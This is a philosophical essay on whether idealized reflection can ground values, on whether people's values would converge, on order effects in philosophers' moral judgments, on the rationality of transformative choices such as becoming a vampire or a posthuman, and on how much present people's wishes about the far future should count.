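He contrasts humans with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in its code. Somebody could make the robot cleverer and better informed, then check the code to confirm that its goal hadn't changed. But anyone who can read the code doesn't need to idealize the robot to find out what it values. Humans have no such code to check, only a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions that idealization is supposed to turn into definite values. We can't require idealization to leave a person's values unchanged, because on this view her values are whatever it produces.

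Idealized reflection may lead to very strange values. A human brain could not hold anything like full information, so Carlsmith imagines an idealized version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This giant shows him its favourite world, where intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny, mirror-like machines that are computing something for which the ordinary Carlsmith has no concept. The giant says warily that it is a bit like happiness, and mentions abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether any of it is conscious, the giant replies that the closest short answer is probably no.

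Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, which he can at least see the appeal of. The giant tells him gravely that this would be a ridiculous mistake. He can't tell whether the giant has found something precious that Carlsmith is too limited to appreciate, or has turned into an alien that grew out of him.

A realist in Carlsmith's position might be just as unsure, but she would think there was a fact to be unsure about. A subjectivist has to ask instead whether this giant's approval is what counts, since a different course of enhancement might have produced a giant that loved puppies.

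### Insight and mind-hacking

Some ways of changing a person's values don count as reflection. If a blow to the head turned an altruist into an egoist, nobody would say that she had discovered what she really valued. Carlsmith gives a harder example, a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly converts its readers to egoism. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Full information presumably includes the contents of novels, so her idealized self would have read it. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the book and an awakening afterward.

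He also imagines machines that produce intense bliss. People who spend time in them come to regard that time as the highest good. They may have learned how good an experience can be, or they may have become addicts who approve of their addiction.

One way to tell persuasion from manipulation is to ask whether the method would have worked for any message. If an orator could convince his audience of anything, the fact that he convinced them of egoism counts for little. But people come to love their home towns and families in much the same way, since they would have loved others if they had grown up elsewhere. This test would reject many of the attachments people most want to keep. It would also allow the novel if the novel works only because of its message about egoism.

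We can check arithmetic, so we know that an orator who persuades people that two plus two is five has misled them, however he did it. A subjectivist has no such check for values, for the reason Enoch gave in his watch example.

### Choosing the procedure

A subjectivist could try to pick out the right procedure without relying on the person's attitudes. Full information is the natural candidate because it would stop someone from drinking petrol he takes for gin, but he only needs to know how to get what he already wants. The woman with three futures wants to know what to want, and she could learn every fact about all three without learning which of her preferences to drop.

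Another defence of full information is that a person who has it has received everything the world could teach her. Carlsmith has some sympathy for this, but the order in which she learned things could still affect what she ends up valuing. Carlsmith imagines a man who meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and befriends her libertarian friends. If he had read other books first or met someone else, he might have come to value quite different things, and learning the rest later might not undo the difference.

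The facts also don't settle how to weigh intuitions against principles. Scientists have some reason to favour simple theories if the truth about nature is often simple. A subjectivist can't defend simple principles in the same way, because on her view there is no truth about value until the weighing is done.

Carlsmith also asks whether the owner of a sick dog should consult a version of the dog with a galaxy-sized brain before having the real dog put down. This seems absurd, and he wonders why a similarly enhanced version of a human should have more authority. Part of the answer is surely that people often want to understand more and to act on what they learn, while dogs, as far as we know, do not. But that answer relies on people's wants, which this approach was supposed to avoid.

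Suppose a person's actual attitudes determine the procedure for reflection. If she trusts quiet reading more than heated argument and would like to become kinder, her idealized self will be kinder and will have read a great deal. Yudkowsky's clause about "the people we wished we were" works similarly. This appeals to subjectivists because nobody imposes the procedure on her from outside.

People also have conflicting attitudes about procedures, so telling a conflicted person to use the procedure she prefers may not settle which one to use. It is also unclear why her views about procedures should take priority over her other views. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a woman wants her co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't want it. Most of us side with the wish, but both are desires of hers, and a subjectivist needs to explain why the desire about a desire should take priority.

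People can also endorse terrible ways of reflecting. Someone might sincerely favour one that forbids her from ever reading critics of her religion, which would leave her permanently ignorant. One could object that she would not want to reflect that way if she were better informed.

That objection makes the account circular because it lets her idealized attitudes determine the procedure, and we need to know which idealization to perform before we can find out which one she would choose once idealized. We could instead require only that the person who comes out of a procedure be glad to have gone through it, but a thorough enough brainwashing would meet that requirement, just as a designer can make servants who approve of their own desires.

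Extra checks don't solve this. Carlsmith considers a procedure in which ten copies of him think for a thousand years, and another ten must endorse each step after a thousand years of thought. He immediately wonders why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or more layers of checking. In ordinary life we stop when more thought is no longer worth the effort. We can't stop for that reason if the procedure's output is supposed to constitute value, because any remaining mistake becomes part of what is valuable.

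### Choosing instead of finding out

Carlsmith concludes that a subjectivist must at some point choose her values, not merely predict them. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can refuse to follow such a self, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact about the world, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

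Idealized selves can remain useful as advisers. Carlsmith often imagines a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time, has unlimited patience and sees other people's lives as vividly as his own. If the ghost said "don't", he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines it copying itself, talking with people from every century and founding a civilisation of ghosts. He would defer to the ghosts early on, but he loses confidence in them as they become harder to understand. Eventually it becomes less clear that there is a fact about whether they have gone wrong. If he then decided whether to trust them, he would be creating an answer more than discovering one.

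This is a believable account of how people use imaginary advisers. Many people would still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after countless years of reflection, they would give the money to strangers. But the account gives up much of idealized endorsement's advantage over present endorsement, which was that it allowed people's present wishes to be wrong. If a person may dismiss her idealized self's advice whenever she dislikes it, the outcome again depends on her present values. Carlsmith can reply that she may still be wrong about the facts, and that choosing after hearing the advice is different from acting on a whim. He admits that he has not worked out what keeps such a choice from being arbitrary.

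The proposal also works better for a single life than for a civilisation. A person who makes herself into someone who loves the crowded future has not harmed anyone. But if she then brings that future about, she has chosen for everyone who would have lived in the other possible futures, and her neighbour may have made himself into someone who loves the human future.

### Two people who accept the same theory

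Most people today agree that health is better than sickness and that poverty is bad. In their Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such agreement doesn't show that she and her neighbour would end up with similar views, because people have hardly begun to reflect. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be near each other whatever directions they take, but over a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will separate them widely. If their headings differ by five degrees, they will be less than a metre apart after ten metres and nearly nine miles apart after a hundred miles.

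Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that advanced AI would let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years. People could also turn themselves into very different kinds of beings as they reflect, and rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities. This much reflection would resolve disagreements that rest on factual errors. For example, two people who differ about euthanasia only because they expect different consequences would presumably come to agree. But small differences in starting values could also grow much larger.

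The comparison with walking is a good reply to anyone who infers future agreement from present agreement. It is not evidence that people will diverge, because it assumes that nothing draws the walkers toward the same place. If both were heading for the same mountain, they could start a hundred miles apart and still meet.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's stronger argument concerns what they call free parameters, the settings that a moral theory needs but leaves unspecified. Suppose Ana and Ben reflect for a very long time and both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total of happiness minus suffering. Before they can say which future is best, they still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences contain the most of it, including experiences that nobody has ever had.

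An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the available resources can support a billion minds, each of which has either serene or ecstatic experiences. Ana scores each serene mind 10 and each ecstatic one 1, while Ben does the reverse. A wholly serene future is then worth 10 billion to Ana but only 1 billion to Ben, and an even split is worth 5.5 billion to each. Although they accept the same theory and the same physics, each thinks the other's ideal future would waste 90% of the possible value.

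A hedonist might reply that Ana and Ben disagree about a fact. If experiences contain measurable amounts of pleasure, one of them has misjudged the amounts, and more information should correct the mistake. They would then agree, but only if the experiences themselves determine how much each amount is worth. Moorhouse and MacAskill direct the argument at anti-realists, who deny that experiences have objective value. For an anti-realist, Ana and Ben may just prefer different kinds of bliss.

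Classical utilitarianism is an unusually simple theory. People who value friendship, knowledge or wild nature as well as happiness have to decide how much of one is worth how much of another, and whether the thousandth masterpiece adds as much as the first. The reflection procedure also requires choices, such as how far it may take a person from her starting point. Shared human nature might settle some of these choices, but it is hard to believe that it settles them all.

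How much the remaining disagreement matters depends on how demanding people are about what makes a future good. Two people's lists of priorities might both begin with curing diseases and ending extreme poverty, and they could work together happily for centuries before the lists diverged. Someone who thinks a future is splendid once its inhabitants are healthy, free and fond of one another may never much mind the divergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill mind it because they think a future that falls slightly short of the best on several of these settings may lose most of its possible value.

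### What philosophers do when the order changes

Psychologists can't observe ideal reflection, but they can test whether careful thinkers give the same answers when irrelevant details change. Experiments have found that ordinary people often don't. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, describes the "expertise defense", the claim that we can learn nothing about trained philosophers from these results.

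Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by showing moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order affected all three groups to a similar degree. It even seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, on which it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who saw the earlier cases in one order, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw them in another.

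They ran a more demanding version with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics, all with graduate degrees, and reported it in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). Each participant judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. One was Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

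People rated Switch 3.2 on average when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, apparently because they brought their rating closer to that of the worse-looking case they had just judged. The order therefore affected how many people gave both actions the same rating.

| Participants and cases | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
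| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics specialists, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The specialists in ethics did no better than other philosophers. Their shift was larger, though the difference was not statistically significant, and this result does not support the expertise defence.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the problem.

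Wording mattered even more than order. In another part of the study, participants chose between saving some of the people threatened by a disaster for certain and gambling on saving all of them. Among philosophers, 79% gambled when told how many people would die under each option, but 32% did when told how many would be saved under the same options. Velleman's worry about how an adviser learns the facts therefore applies even to philosophers, whose profession is careful argument.

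The results are weaker evidence about reflection than they may appear. The rise from 24% to 45% could have happened even if only about a fifth of the participants were open to influence and the rest had settled views. The 2015 study also did not replicate the earlier finding about principles, since 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after one order and 62% after the other. Finally, a minute and a half of thought is far from the reflection Brandt or Railton had in mind.

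An ideal judge would see the cases in every order and know about the order effect. She might find that she rates Push and Switch equally when Push comes first but differently when Switch comes first. She would then have to decide which answer to keep, as the woman with three futures has to decide which preference to drop. The experiments don't show whether she would find a good reason for her decision, but they make it harder to assume that training and careful thought will remove the influence of order without anyone noticing it and deciding what to do about it.

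Even if each person's answers are stable, different people's answers may not converge. Philosophers have argued about the doctrine of double effect for decades, but only about 60% of those in the study accepted it, compared with 51% to 58% of the other academics. This is limited evidence about the effect of reflection, because the comparison is between different people rather than the same people before and after they studied philosophy.

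A direct test would divide people who disagree into separate groups, have each group deliberate at length without contact with the others, and measure whether the groups' views moved closer together. The test would need several groups because agreement within one might only reflect conformity. Even if the groups agreed after a month, that would be little evidence of whether minds would agree after reflecting for a million years and modifying themselves along the way.

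### Doing without a single answer

A defender of idealized endorsement can fall back on the conclusions that all reasonable procedures of reflection share. Carlsmith doubts that any plausible version of him would want to spend everything on torturing cats or eating bricks, so he can call those choices mistakes without choosing among the versions. The woman comparing three futures can likewise reject a fourth in which trillions of minds are in agony, because she would prefer each of the other three wherever she started reflecting.

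But somebody has to decide which procedures are reasonable. If the list includes one that produces a lover of agony, the procedures no longer all give the same answer about the fourth future. If the defender excludes it for that reason, she is relying on her own view that agony is bad, and the agreement among the remaining procedures adds little support to that view. She can reduce the problem by excluding only procedures with some other defect, such as drugging people or giving them false information. But the egoist novel has no such defect, so it would stay on the list. The remaining procedures may well also give different answers about the human future and the digital one.

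Another reply is to accept that some questions about value have no answer. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are plainly bald. Similarly, the agonised future might be plainly worse than the others even if none of the other three is best. That wouldn't make those three equal in value. If the crowded and human futures were exactly equal, one extra happy mind would make the crowded one better. It is hard to believe that one mind among trillions could decide which future is better, so reflection seems unable to rank these futures precisely.

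Someone who accepts this but has no firm views can still sensibly defer to reflection. If the procedures lead to the same answer, she gains by following them, and if they don't, no outcome is a mistake. A woman who loves humanity has more to lose by her present values, because one procedure might lead her to give up that love when an equally good one would have strengthened it. She therefore has some reason to prefer procedures that change her less.

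Convergence, if it happened, could also be evidence for realism. If people with very different upbringings reflected in different ways, without influencing one another, and all arrived at the same detailed view of the best future, it would be natural to suspect that they had discovered a truth about value. Failure to converge would be weaker evidence against realism, since people can miss a truth for many reasons.

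The strength of the evidence would depend on who agreed. Street could explain agreement among humans by their common ancestry, at least on matters such as pain and children. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that common ancestry would produce agreement on everything else, so they don't expect humans to converge only with one another. If something about the world leads reflective minds towards one view, there is no obvious reason why it should lead only human minds there.

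Agreement with aliens who had evolved separately would therefore be much stronger evidence than agreement among ourselves. Agreement with the digital minds would be weaker evidence than agreement with the aliens, because humans would have designed the first digital minds and probably taught them what to value.

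## Whether it can be rational to choose a posthuman life

A human who became one of the digital minds would be a better witness than a designed mind, because she could remember both kinds of life. But she could testify only after the change had altered what she valued. Anyone who wanted to follow her would have to decide whether to become a posthuman, a being descended from humans but with capacities far outside the present human range. Philosophers disagree about whether a person could make that choice rationally, and much of their discussion starts from a story about vampires.

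### Paul's vampires

In a talk called *The Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a modern vampire, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. You would be immortal, fast and strong. Your friends and relatives have all done it, and they tell you that it is fabulous and they have new senses.

A post on Oxford University Press's blog starts from a much smaller decision, whether to take an umbrella. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain. Carrying the umbrella is worth 6 to you in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 if you stay dry and −10 if you get wet. The expected utility of leaving it, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, is

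0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4,

so you should take it. You can supply these values because you have been wet before, and the person who gets wet will mind it about as much as you expect.

Becoming a vampire is a transformative experience, meaning that it teaches you something you could not have known beforehand and changes what you value. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014), in a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2017), that you cannot know what it is like to be a vampire until you are one. You therefore cannot compare that life with your present one, and an expected utility calculation lacks a value for it. Even if you had that value, your preferences might change. You might love sunlight and find blood disgusting now, but feel the opposite as a vampire a month later. Expected utility theory has no rule for choosing between your present preferences and your later ones.

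As Bykvist (2015) explains in his review *Transformative Experience*, Paul thinks the choice can still be rational if you value discovering what the new life is like, whether it turns out to be good or bad. You have been curious before, so you can judge now how much discovery matters to you.

Curiosity is a good reason to try a strange fruit but a weaker reason to become a vampire, because you would learn what being a vampire is like fairly soon and then have to remain one for centuries. Staying human would also teach you something, such as what it is like to be old. Hardly anyone would catch a painful disease to find out how it feels. Paul can reply that we already know enough about such diseases to avoid them, but then our estimate of how bad the experience would be outweighs the value of discovery. If rough estimates can guide that decision, they might also help us decide whether to become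 vampires.

### Asking people who have changed

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats uncertainty about the value of a new life much like uncertainty about the weather: you list the values it might have for you and give each a probability. The obvious way to get an estimate is to ask those who have already become vampires. In *Arguing with the Vampire*, Bloom (2019) uses a conversation with a vampire to explore how much such testimony should influence the decision to become one.

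Suppose that 1,000 vampires who used to be human score their new lives out of 10. 700 give an 8, 200 give a 5 and 100 give a 1, so the average is 6.7. If you expect the rest of your human life to score 6, and you have no reason to think you differ from the people in the survey, it is rational to become a vampire. You still don't know what it is like to be one, but you can make this calculation with only an estimate of how good it is likely to be.

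Paul objects that someone who decides this way is not choosing authentically, because she lets other people's reports replace her own sense of how she wants to live. But a patient choosing between two operations relies on similar figures from former patients, and few people would call her inauthentic. She and the former patients mostly want the same things, such as less pain, whereas the vampires rated their lives by vampire values, which the person deciding whether to become one may not share.

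The survey may also have more ordinary faults. The first people to accept were probably the keenest, and those who hated the result may have killed themselves before anyone could interview them. Researchers could fix much of this by choosing randomly among volunteers and following all of them. Good data can therefore make up for much of the chooser's ignorance, but the chooser still has to decide whose values count.

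### Weighing the present self against the later one

Pettigrew wrote his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* after trying for a long time to decide whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He proposes that a person in this position should treat herself as a group of selves with different values, and choose by a weighted average of their utilities.

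Suppose a woman now rates becoming a vampire at −10, and her later vampire self would rate it at +50. Both rate staying human at 0. If her present self has weight *w* and the later one has the rest, the value of the transformation is

*w* × (−10) + (1 − *w*) × 50 = 50 − 60*w*.

This is positive if *w* is less than 5/6, and the two options tie at 5/6. Refusing is better only if she gives her present self more than five times as much weight as her later one.

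It is hard to say what should determine the weight. If the selves count equally, the result is +20, so she should accept. If every year of life counts equally, the result favours the vampire even more. If the woman is 40 and would be a vampire for a thousand years, her human years would get less than 4% of the weight.

She might instead give a later self less weight the less the two have in common. Parfit thought it could be rational to care less about one's own future where the psychological connections to it are weaker. If the vampire's weight fell to a tenth, the transformation would be worth −4, and she should refuse. This fits the common feeling that a very different later self is almost a stranger. But the same reasoning would let a young smoker discount the damage to his lungs in old age, and she would have to discount the vampire's agony as much as its delight.

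The woman could let her present self choose the weights, but a self that dislikes the prospect could give itself more than 5/6 of the weight. The two selves also may not use the same scale. If vampires exaggerate, so that their 50 equals 25 on her scale, the threshold falls from 5/6 to 5/7.

But the vampire will exist only if the woman accepts. If she refuses, there will be an older human self, who may also rate the transformation at −10. If so, weighting all three selves equally gives an average of +10, half the previous result. The average is still positive if the vampire has more than a sixth of the total weight, but an equal share is now a third instead of a half.

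Averaging also needs some limit on approval produced by the change itself, since a sufficiently enthusiastic later self can overrule almost any objection.

### Leaping, drifting and learning

Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about such choices before Paul did (Oxford University Press blog, 2021). In *Big Decisions*, an essay reprinted in her 2017 collection *Normal Rationality*, she compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. A very small decision might be which of several identical soup tins to take from a shelf, when the shopper has no reason to prefer any of them. She has plenty of reasons when deciding whether to emigrate or have a child, but such a large decision may change which of them she cares about.

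Ullmann-Margalit uses the term "opting" for knowingly making a decision that will transform the person who makes it and that she cannot reverse. She contrasts this with converting, in which a person's outlook changes suddenly, and drifting, in which small steps lead to an outcome the person never chose. One of her examples is a man who put off having children because his friends had become boring after having theirs. He then had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He had predicted the change correctly, so better information would not obviously have told him whether to have a child.

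Agnes Callard thinks that people seldom change their values in one leap. *Aspiration*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of her book of the same name, explains that she rejects the idea that people simply make a decision and the transformation then unfolds by itself. Prospective parents imagine having children, read about it and spend time with other people's children. As Thomason says in another review, they "don't walk a cliff". A couple's decision to go ahead is only one part of a longer change.

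Callard calls this gradual work of learning to value something aspiration. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), she gives the example of someone who sets out to appreciate classical music. He can't yet hear most of what is good about it, but he knows his appreciation is defective and wants to improve it. She calls his reason for listening proleptic, because it anticipates a value he does not yet fully grasp. He can act on this reason rationally without pretending he already loves the music.

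A person could approach posthuman life in this way. She might try one new sense for a month, talk to people who had kept theirs for years, and then decide whether to keep hers. Each step would teach her something about the next, and she could stop. Paul's example rules this out because the vampires make a single offer, but real enhancements might not have to be offered that way.

Gradual change isn't enough to make the result trustworthy, since drift and conditioning can also be gradual. Callard's aspirant differs because he is trying to correct a defect in his own appreciation. But that description assumes the music has a value he is missing. A man who trained himself to love slot machines could describe himself the same way. As with Carlsmith's bliss machines, a subjectivist would have trouble saying whether he had learned something or become an addict.

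### Bostrom's hope and Agar's warning

The woman who rates the transformation at −10 may be mistaken by her own standards if the philosopher Nick Bostrom is right. Under Lewis's test, something is valuable for us if we would want to want it when fully imagining it. Posthuman forms of friendship or music might already pass this test, even though we can't fully imagine them with our present brains. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom asks what Beethoven and Goethe might have become if they were still alive. He admits that they might be "rigid old grumps", but they might also have reached a maturity that no human lifespan allows.

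In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as someone with at least one posthuman capacity and focuses on healthy lifespan, cognition and emotion. He argues that some posthuman ways of being would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be very good for us. He describes the change as a series of improvements that most people would welcome, including clearer thought and a 170th birthday in excellent health. If the woman's fully acquainted present self would rate the result at, say, +30, her two selves no longer disagree about whether to accept, so the weights don't matter.

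The argument establishes only a possibility, since she might equally find, once fully acquainted with posthuman life, that it is worse than she had feared. She therefore has better reason to explore it than to commit to it, and in *Transhumanist Values* Bostrom mainly argues for being able to explore.

In *Humanity's End*, Agar (2010) accepts modest enhancements but opposes radical ones, which would take people far beyond human limits. Neil Levy, in a comment on the book, describes its central idea as a "species-relative conception of valuable experiences". An experience that humans are right to value may have no value for posthumans, and vice versa. Suppose a woman became so intelligent that her husband's conversation interested her about as much as a toddler's. Though he had not changed, the marriage would have lost much of what she valued in it. She might not mind afterwards, but the prospect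 would be no less of a loss to her now.

Growing up also separates people from things they once loved. A six-year-old might be horrified to learn that she will stop caring about her dolls, yet few of us think she should stay six. Agar can answer that adulthood is the ordinary continuation of a human life, and that parents who have been through it can guide her. The second point is stronger, because the first matters only if we already accept that value is relative to species. If having guides is what matters, the first posthumans would take a greater risk than later ones.

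Agar's warning is strongest for someone whose attachments could not survive the change. According to a summary of the 2013 version of his essay, Bostrom considers commitments to particular people and projects as one of three reasons for doubt, alongside personal identity and ways of life. But in Paul's story, all your friends and relatives are already vampires, so refusing to become one might separate you from them.

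Agar has a separate argument against uploading, which means replacing a biological brain with a computer copy of the mind. We do not know whether the copy would be conscious. If it is not, a person who uploads herself dies and leaves behind a machine that acts like her. Agar thinks she should not take that risk if she could get similar benefits by improving her biological brain. A survey of uploaded copies would not reassure her, because an unconscious copy could rate its new life 8 out of 10 just as easily as a conscious one.

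### How well people foresee ordinary change

If the woman turned down the vampires, her values would still change as human values do, and her older self might regret the refusal. People may underestimate such change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people and concluded that people of every age expect to change less than they will.

In the first study, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68, recruited through a French television programme's website, completed a short personality questionnaire. Some then answered it again as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. Quoidbach and colleagues compared the change each age group predicted with the change people ten years older remembered, such as 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories. The younger group consistently predicted less change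 than the older group reported.

The same happened when 2,717 people rated the importance of ten values, such as security and success, and when 7,130 people said whether their best friend and their favourite music, food, holiday and hobby had changed or would change. In an experiment with 170 people, some said they would pay an average of $129 now to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay an average of $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week.

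Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers had not followed anyone over time to measure how much they actually changed, so the older people might have exaggerated how different they used to be. He also thought the concert comparison was unfair, because fans of an old favourite band may have disliked its later albums or already seen it many times.

Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to check the memories against a separate survey that tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. Their measure of agreement, on which a higher number means less change, was 0.52 for the Americans' actual scores, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change, so memory looked accurate and prediction did not. But some of the Americans' apparent change may have come from mood or careless answers on either occasion. People who describe their present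 and future selves in one sitting produce less of this noise, so real change may have been closer to the predictions than the figures suggest.

Jarrett also pointed out that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. If a woman thinks she is equally likely to become two points more outgoing or two points less, her best guess may be her present score. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, as a person, and they still found the gap. Some of the gap could reflect accurate expectations, though. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted but expected little further change, which roughly matches how those traits develop.

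Later research on life satisfaction did follow the same people. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction*, used three surveys of 2,390 Americans, about nine years apart. They found that 37.7% predicted the amount of change accurately, 26.4% expected too much and 35.9% too little. They stressed that most people did not expect too little change, though more people expected too little than too much.

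Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that averages hide changes in individuals. If one person's satisfaction rises by two points and another's falls by two, the average stays the same although both have changed. In their own analysis of the data, they found that people underestimated the size of the change by 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This error is small, and random noise in the later answers could account for some or all of it.

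The evidence about personality is stronger. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants thought personality traits change less than nearly all the others. But in surveys that followed 166,971 people in four countries, average levels of these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction or income, and often more. The participants were judging people in general, however, and people usually expect others to change more than they will themselves.

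The woman deciding whether to become a vampire should probably assume that her present values are less permanent than they feel. That gives her some reason not to treat them as decisive, but these studies do not show how much weight she should give them. They also concern ordinary changes over a human life, so they are little help in predicting how she would feel about drinking blood as a vampire.

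### When a civilisation has to choose

A person considering the vampires' offer can ask her friends, but the first civilisation to become digital would have no earlier civilisation to ask. It could let volunteers go first and report on their experience for decades. But the volunteers' happiness could depend on human friends and on institutions that humans still ran, so their reports would be an imperfect guide to life in a world without humans.

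Trials could still be worth a long delay. Suppose a digital civilisation is equally likely to have a value of 150 or −50, compared with 0 for a human one. Changing at once has an expected value of 50. If a century of trials would show which value was correct, and humanity changed only in the good case, the expected value would be 75. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the delay itself reduces expected value by less than 25.

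If the change were easy to reverse, there would be less reason to wait, because humanity could try it and return if it went badly. But even if the digital minds knew how to restore biological life, they might have stopped wanting to, and the people who had rated the result −50 would no longer be there to insist on it.

The people who choose may also never experience the result. Paul's proposal is then much less appealing, because someone who votes in 2100 for a digital civilisation in 3000 will not discover what it is like. She might want others to find out, but her curiosity is a poor reason to decide what kind of beings they will be.

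Pettigrew's weights also change meaning when the losses and gains fall on different people. A woman who accepts −10 for a later +50 expects to benefit from the sacrifice herself. If the −10 falls on people alive now and the +50 goes to strangers a thousand years from now, the weights divide consideration between different people. Psychological connection seems the wrong basis for that division, since a driver has to brake for pedestrians even though she has no such connection to them.

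In the original story, biological humanity ends through the separate choices of many couples, without any vote. Ullmann-Margalit would call this drifting, on a scale where no single person need ever face the question Paul raises with the vampire example. A civilisation could instead try to aspire, with each generation testing a few changes and teaching the next what it had learned. But the people who began the process would die long before anyone fully appreciated the value they had been reaching for, and their descendants might struggle to tell whether they were still pursuing the same value.

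## How much present people's wishes about the far future should count

People alive today can care how the year 3000 goes, though they will be dead long before then. Suppose a woman today wants biological humanity to continue, and it does. Her wish might matter because fulfilling it makes her own life better, which would add to the value of that future. It might also matter because she has a right to a say, which she could have even if getting her way did not benefit her.

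### Getting what you want without knowing it

According to one argument, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants, even if she never finds out. So if a woman wanted humanity to continue and it does, her life has gone better, even though she died nine centuries earlier.

Cases of deception make the second step attractive. *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* (Lukas 2010) retells Thomas Nagel's story of a businessman who is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. They are all pretending, and he never finds out. Most of us think his life is going worse than he believes. If what matters is getting what we want, this is easy to explain, because he wanted their love and not just the impression of it.

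The first step is harder to accept. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger later recovers. He finds it implausible that this recovery makes his own life go better. It seems similarly implausible that fulfilling the woman's wish would make her life go better, since the people of the year 3000 are strangers she will never even meet.

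Lukas accepts the conclusion that Parfit finds implausible. He wants people in the 29th century to flourish, and he thinks it is good for him if they do. On his theory, every fulfilled desire benefits the person who has it by an amount equal to the desire's intensity. One might object that nothing about Parfit changes when the stranger recovers. Lukas replies that Parfit benefits from the combination of his wanting the recovery and its happening, not from the recovery alone, and that this combination is a fact about Parfit's life, just as whether someone's beliefs are true is a fact about hers.

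That seems right, but a fact can belong to a person's life without benefiting her. A biographer would record that the woman was born in Lima, but that doesn't mean being born there was good for her. Lukas also mentions, but sets aside, the objection that theories like his leave no room for self-sacrifice. Suppose the woman gives her savings to a fund for people in the 29th century and spends her old age in a cold flat. If she wanted them to flourish more than she wanted to be warm, and they do flourish, the theory implies that she benefited overall, but most of us would say that she made a sacrifice.

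Parfit's alternative, the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. He strongly wants Venice never to be destroyed, but if a flood destroyed it after his death, his life would be no worse on this theory. If he had worked for fifty years to save the city, the flood would mean his work had been in vain, and the theory implies that his life would be worse.

Lukas objects that anyone can rephrase a wish so that it is about her own life. Instead of wanting the stranger to recover, Parfit could want to live a life in a world where the stranger recovers. Parfit answers that such a wish is not really about his life. If he cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where someone later cut his cheek, but nothing has happened to Confucius. This answer is persuasive in the case of Confucius, but it doesn't supply a general test for whether a wish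 is about one's own life.

James Griffin, whom Lukas quotes, suggests looking at a person's central ends. Griffin wants a stranger on a train to succeed and his own children to prosper, but the success of his life depends only on the second. Strength of feeling can't be what makes an end central. Lukas points out that he intensely wants the Earth to stay in its orbit for the next few days, and that is hardly one of his ends. Whether a person has tried to bring something about seems a better test.

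If so, some people have a stake in what happens in the year 3000. A teacher who spends her life keeping a small language alive, so that children will go on speaking it, may have partly failed if there are no more children. Most people have never done such work. Their wish that humanity continue is sincere, but it resembles Parfit's wish that Venice survive before he has done anything to save it.

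### Wishes that outlast the person, and wishes that don't

Even a wish about one's own life can lose its importance. Richard Brandt gave the example of a six-year-old who decides that he wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. By then, he may hate the idea. Nobody thinks his parents should start saving for the ticket, or that he should go because he wanted to as a boy. The philosopher Chris Heathwood reports that Brandt, who had once defended a desire theory of welfare, later concluded that no version of it could handle changing desires.

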